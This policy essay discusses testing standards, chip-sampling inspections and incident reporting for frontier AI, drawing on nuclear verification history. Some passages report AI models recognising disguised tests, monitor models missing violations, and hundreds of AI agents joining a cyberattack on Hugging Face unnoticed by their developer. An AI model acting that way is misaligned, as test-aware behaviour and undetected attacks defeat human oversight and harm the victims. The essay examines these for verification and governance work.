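Stigma also works better against specific conduct than against frontier AI as a whole. Hundreds of millions of people use and like AI models, which was never true of landmines, and a campaign to make building these models shameful would have to overcome their popularity. Stigmatizing the sale of a powerful model that no independent expert had tested would be much easier, particularly after an accident. The rule would need to be as clear as the landmine ban, under which anybody could tell whether a weapon was prohibited. "Develop responsibly" is too vague,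 but "test before release" is nearly clear enough if governments agree on the tests.

Differences in the rules that allied armies follow could help a little to restrain military AI. If several European forces bought only models that had passed a shared set of tests, American contractors would want to pass them, and the Pentagon might find it convenient to accept the same results. Allied countries would probably decline to sign a treaty that forbade them to work with any army using frontier AI, as Sweden declined to sign the nuclear ban after considering it.

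Domestic campaigns are the most promising route in the United States. Foreign agreements give American campaigners and legislators a text to copy and a reply to those who say no other country would accept such rules. California and New York have already passed laws on frontier models, so other states could base their own laws on a coalition's tests. Chinese activists have far less freedom to campaign against their government's policy. A norm that spread this way would therefore affect American companies first, and opponents would say it was helping China.

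The norms against landmines and cluster munitions also worked slowly. Obama's ban on producing landmines came 17 years after the treaty, and Singapore's manufacturer left the business a year later. Textron stopped making cluster munitions eight years after the 2008 ban. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so a norm on AI would have to work far faster. A testing standard might work that quickly, because most leading American developers already let outsiders test some models and would only need to do so more consistently. A halt would require companies and governments to give up something they value highly, so the nuclear ban is the closer precedent for it.

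## Testing and inspection methods built in advance

A shared testing standard could spread faster than the weapons bans did, but only if the tests already exist. A limit on AI training would also need inspectors who know what to look for in a data centre. Middle powers can develop the tests and prepare the inspectors before the United States or China signs anything, and some of them have done similar work on nuclear weapons.

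### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

In the 1950s, governments disagreed about whether anyone could detect a secret underground nuclear test. After the first fully contained underground explosion, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected its shock waves no farther than 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, according to *The GSE Story* (2025), a history by Console, an Italian seismologist who took part in much of the later work.

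Experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and considered a network of up to 170 monitoring posts. For tremors as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, the network could have identified about 90% of earthquakes as natural. Inspectors would have had to check the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. Nobody built the network, and in 1963 the two governments were still arguing over how many inspections to allow. They settled for a treaty that let them keep testing underground.

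Ten years later two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings of experts would never produce anything usable. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. A Swede chaired it and a Norwegian was its scientific secretary. The group then ran three large trials, mostly using data from natural earthquakes:

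- In 1984, stations exchanged short summaries of each tremor, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over the network that weather services use.
- In 1991, they added full recordings, which were far larger, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.
- The last trial tested a prototype of a single international data centre. It began full operation on 1 January 1995, as Ringdal (1996) records, while diplomats were still negotiating the test ban.

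The 1996 treaty adopted much of this design. The planners of the last trial envisaged 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, and the treaty specifies 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. Its networks for detecting radioactive particles, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air follow the same model. Formal negotiations took less than three years, and it surely helped that diplomats could watch a working seismic network during the talks.

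The Group of Scientific Experts is only partly a precedent for acting without the great powers. Sweden started the group, but American experts attended its first session and Soviet experts had joined by the summer of 1977. A later progress report by the group also lists contributors from China. A network without Soviet stations would have been much less useful for monitoring Soviet tests. A coalition that copied the method for AI should therefore invite American and Chinese specialists from the start, even if their governments refuse to discuss a treaty.

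### British and Norwegian warhead inspections

In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. They wrote a mock treaty between two invented countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania, and acted it out.

In their first exercises, in 2008 and 2009, Britain and Norway swapped their real roles. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors, so nobody could give away a real secret. In June 2009 they also tried out two prototypes of an information barrier, as the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported. This device measures radiation from a sealed object but shows inspectors only whether the object passes an agreed test. The test was whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeded a set value. The partners tested early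 versions on a substitute for plutonium, then tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012.

A third exercise, held at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, went badly. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the British hosts withheld the building plans and described the facility so vaguely that the Norwegian inspectors misunderstood its purpose. The inspectors could not work out how somebody might smuggle material away, and they could not judge the seals on the containers because the hosts would not explain how the containers were made. Fire and explosives rules also left them less time. A separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that trust between hosts and inspectors could easily break down, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

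No treaty has adopted these methods, because no nuclear power has agreed to let foreigners verify the dismantling of its warheads. The work has contributed to larger trials, including one that Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States held at a British air base in 2017. Norway and Britain concluded that a host can draft general plans for admitting inspectors before any treaty exists, though it must settle the details with its treaty partner.

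AI developers would raise similar objections to inspection. A company would fear that inspectors might steal its model weights or learn its training methods, and its government would fear that a rival would benefit. With an information barrier at a data centre, inspectors would learn only whether a training run had exceeded the limit.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute tests

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most advanced public body for testing AI outside the United States and China. The government founded it in November 2023, and leading developers have let it test many of their models before release. It also publishes a free testing tool called Inspect. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that several other national institutes use the tool, including the American one. If governments already run their tests on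 the same software, they have less to settle when they negotiate a common standard.

The AI Security Institute's tests this year showed how quickly such a standard could go out of date. The institute had earlier found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February, and that the strongest models released since then are improving even faster. The institute also tested two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Their hacking skills roughly matched those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

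On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, summarised the risks for the prime minister in a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but said they were highly uncertain.

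ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, reports that in 85% of trial runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. A model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. The institute also used GPT-6.2 Astra to check another model's behaviour. It missed 19% of the known violations, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.

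People cannot easily take over the checking. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 of their records, and people read roughly 50 of those.

These findings weaken the case for relying on tests before release, which are most of what governments have asked for so far. They also suggest that a treaty should name a body that can revise its tests every few months, because a treaty that specified today's tests would soon oblige members to run tests that newer models could recognise.

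### The institute network, Singapore and the UN panel

Britain's institute belongs to a network of similar bodies that began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

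The network's members have run joint trials a little like the seismologists'. In early 2025 they put the same questions to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards still worked outside English. Later that year they tried out tests for AI agents. This work is slow, but two governments can accept each other's results only if their testers measure the same thing in the same way.

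China is not a member of the network, and Chinese organisations set up their own counterpart in 2025, so a meeting of both sides needs another host. Singapore has taken on some of that role. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on a list of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, which covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. The researchers did not speak for their governments, and a list of research topics commits nobody to restraint, but the seismologists also began by agreeing on what they needed to find out.

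The United Nations has created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. It summarises research for governments and does not test models or inspect anything. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026, although the United States voted against their appointment. The panel could help decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to trigger a treaty's stricter duties. Its findings would influence the Indonesian or Kenyan government more than a British letter would, though perhaps they would influence the US government less.

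### From testing a model to checking a limit on training

All these bodies mainly study existing models. An institute can test a model that a company hands over, but it cannot tell whether the company has a stronger, undisclosed one. To check compliance with a limit on training, inspectors would have to know where the large clusters of chips are, how much computing they have done, and whether that computing was for training.

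In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this. Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was working on. The owner would declare its training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their records matched the declarations. If a hidden run uses a share *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

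1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a data centre with 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the cheat spreads the run over a year so that it uses less of the data centre at any one time.

| Limit on training (operations) | Chips the hidden run needs | Share of the data centre | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
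|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 80 | 0.08% | About 3,800 |
| 10²⁵ | About 800 | 0.8% | About 380 |
| 10²⁶ | About 8,000 | 8% | About 40 |

A loose limit would be fairly easy to check, but the strict limit in some draft treaties would take about a hundred times as much work. These estimates are also valid only if the records are truthful. A cheat would try to forge them, so somebody has to design tamper-resistant records and test them by attacking them. Sampling also can't detect anything in data centres that inspectors don't know about.

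Distinguishing training from ordinary use is also getting harder. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. While the model produces those attempts, its chips do much the same work as when it answers customers. Inspectors might therefore need to see some of the chips' output, which companies would resist more than a visit to count machines.

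Model tests and chip inspections would complement each other. A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, but its behaviour does not change the number of chips in the building.

### Trials on a coalition's own territory

A coalition could begin with a register of large data centres. A site that draws 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,000 H100-class chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks and 10²⁶ in just over a year. Newer chips would be faster. If members required owners to declare every site above that size, with the number and type of its AI chips, the register would cover almost every site where a company could do a very large training run quickly. Members would also have to count sites with the same owner together, because a developer can split a run between buildings.

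An EU energy-efficiency law already requires operators of most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report energy use each year. Operators do not have to report which chips the centres contain or who uses them, but governments could add those questions to the existing form.

Mock inspections could come next. Publicly funded supercomputers would be the obvious sites, since no private company could refuse entry. Britain has one in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia processors, and Germany has a much larger one in Jülich. Norwegian inspectors might visit Bristol with the hosts' declaration of the machine's work that month. The hosts would have secretly started one undeclared training run, or perhaps none. After several rounds, both sides would know how often inspectors missed an undeclared run and how often they accused an honest host.

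The warhead exercises suggest that the partners should agree beforehand on what terms such as "training run" mean, and allow for several visits. They also suggest having some hosts cooperate and others obstruct, because the inspectors in 2010 learned most from a host that was protecting its secrets. The results would still not transfer perfectly to a commercial site, which might hold 20 times as many chips and have far more to hide.

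Shared incident reports are the easiest method to set up. The Paris Call's signatories have agreed only to explore a mechanism for them, and the EU places its reporting duties on the companies that supply the models. But a developer may not know what its own system has done. ai-monitor reports that around 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

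A country with no frontier developer can still collect reports of any attacks by AI agents on its hospitals, ministries and companies. Britain's cyber agency already counts AI-assisted attacks, and recorded more in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott. A planned British law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, the UK Prime Minister's Office says. If Kenya, Finland and Canada used the same reporting form, they might notice before the developer does that one model was behind incidents in all three countries.

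The United States might even contribute. President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The two sides could exchange reports without a treaty.

### Access that others can withdraw

A coalition can test frontier models only while American companies and the American government allow it. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

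An American official explained that the companies were American and that the request was policy for every new frontier model. Britain had not signed the September Call three days earlier, so the request was hardly a punishment for signing. The administration reversed its position in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even in that short time, a developer could release a new model before any foreign tester had seen it.

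The institute had no legal power to insist. MPs on the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained about this in November. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), notes that the institute is not a regulator and lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. A law granting these powers would help if a company was unwilling to cooperate. But if Washington had forbidden the company to share the model, the company would have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain.

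But much of the preparation needs no such consent. Anyone can download and test open-weight models, which are now only months behind the best closed ones. A coalition can also register its own data centres, practise inspections in them and collect reports from victims in its member countries. It would learn less about the newest American models that way, but it would still learn how to inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute should do more such work, particularly on verification, because it belongs to neither AI superpower and could act as an honest broker.

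Supporters of this work argue that it removes one excuse for refusing to negotiate, the claim that nobody could check a limit on training. That claim is hard to rebut today, but it would be easier if Norwegian inspectors had found nine out of ten hidden training runs in Bristol and published their methods. The people most likely to be persuaded are officials who would accept a limit if they trusted the other side to keep it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China may both be in that position.

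Tested verification methods cannot persuade a government that objects to the limit itself. American senators who opposed the test ban in 1999 argued that it could not be verified, although the seismologists had spent two decades showing how much a network could detect. The network also made no difference to India, which had other reasons for staying out. Better inspections would not sway American leaders who expect to win the AI race, either.

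Time is the other difficulty. The Group of Scientific Experts had existed for almost 18 years when formal test ban negotiations began. According to The Straits Times, Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the G20 summit in November 2027 to act. Inspectors would need several rounds of practice before the summit, so the first mock inspection would have to happen by about next spring.
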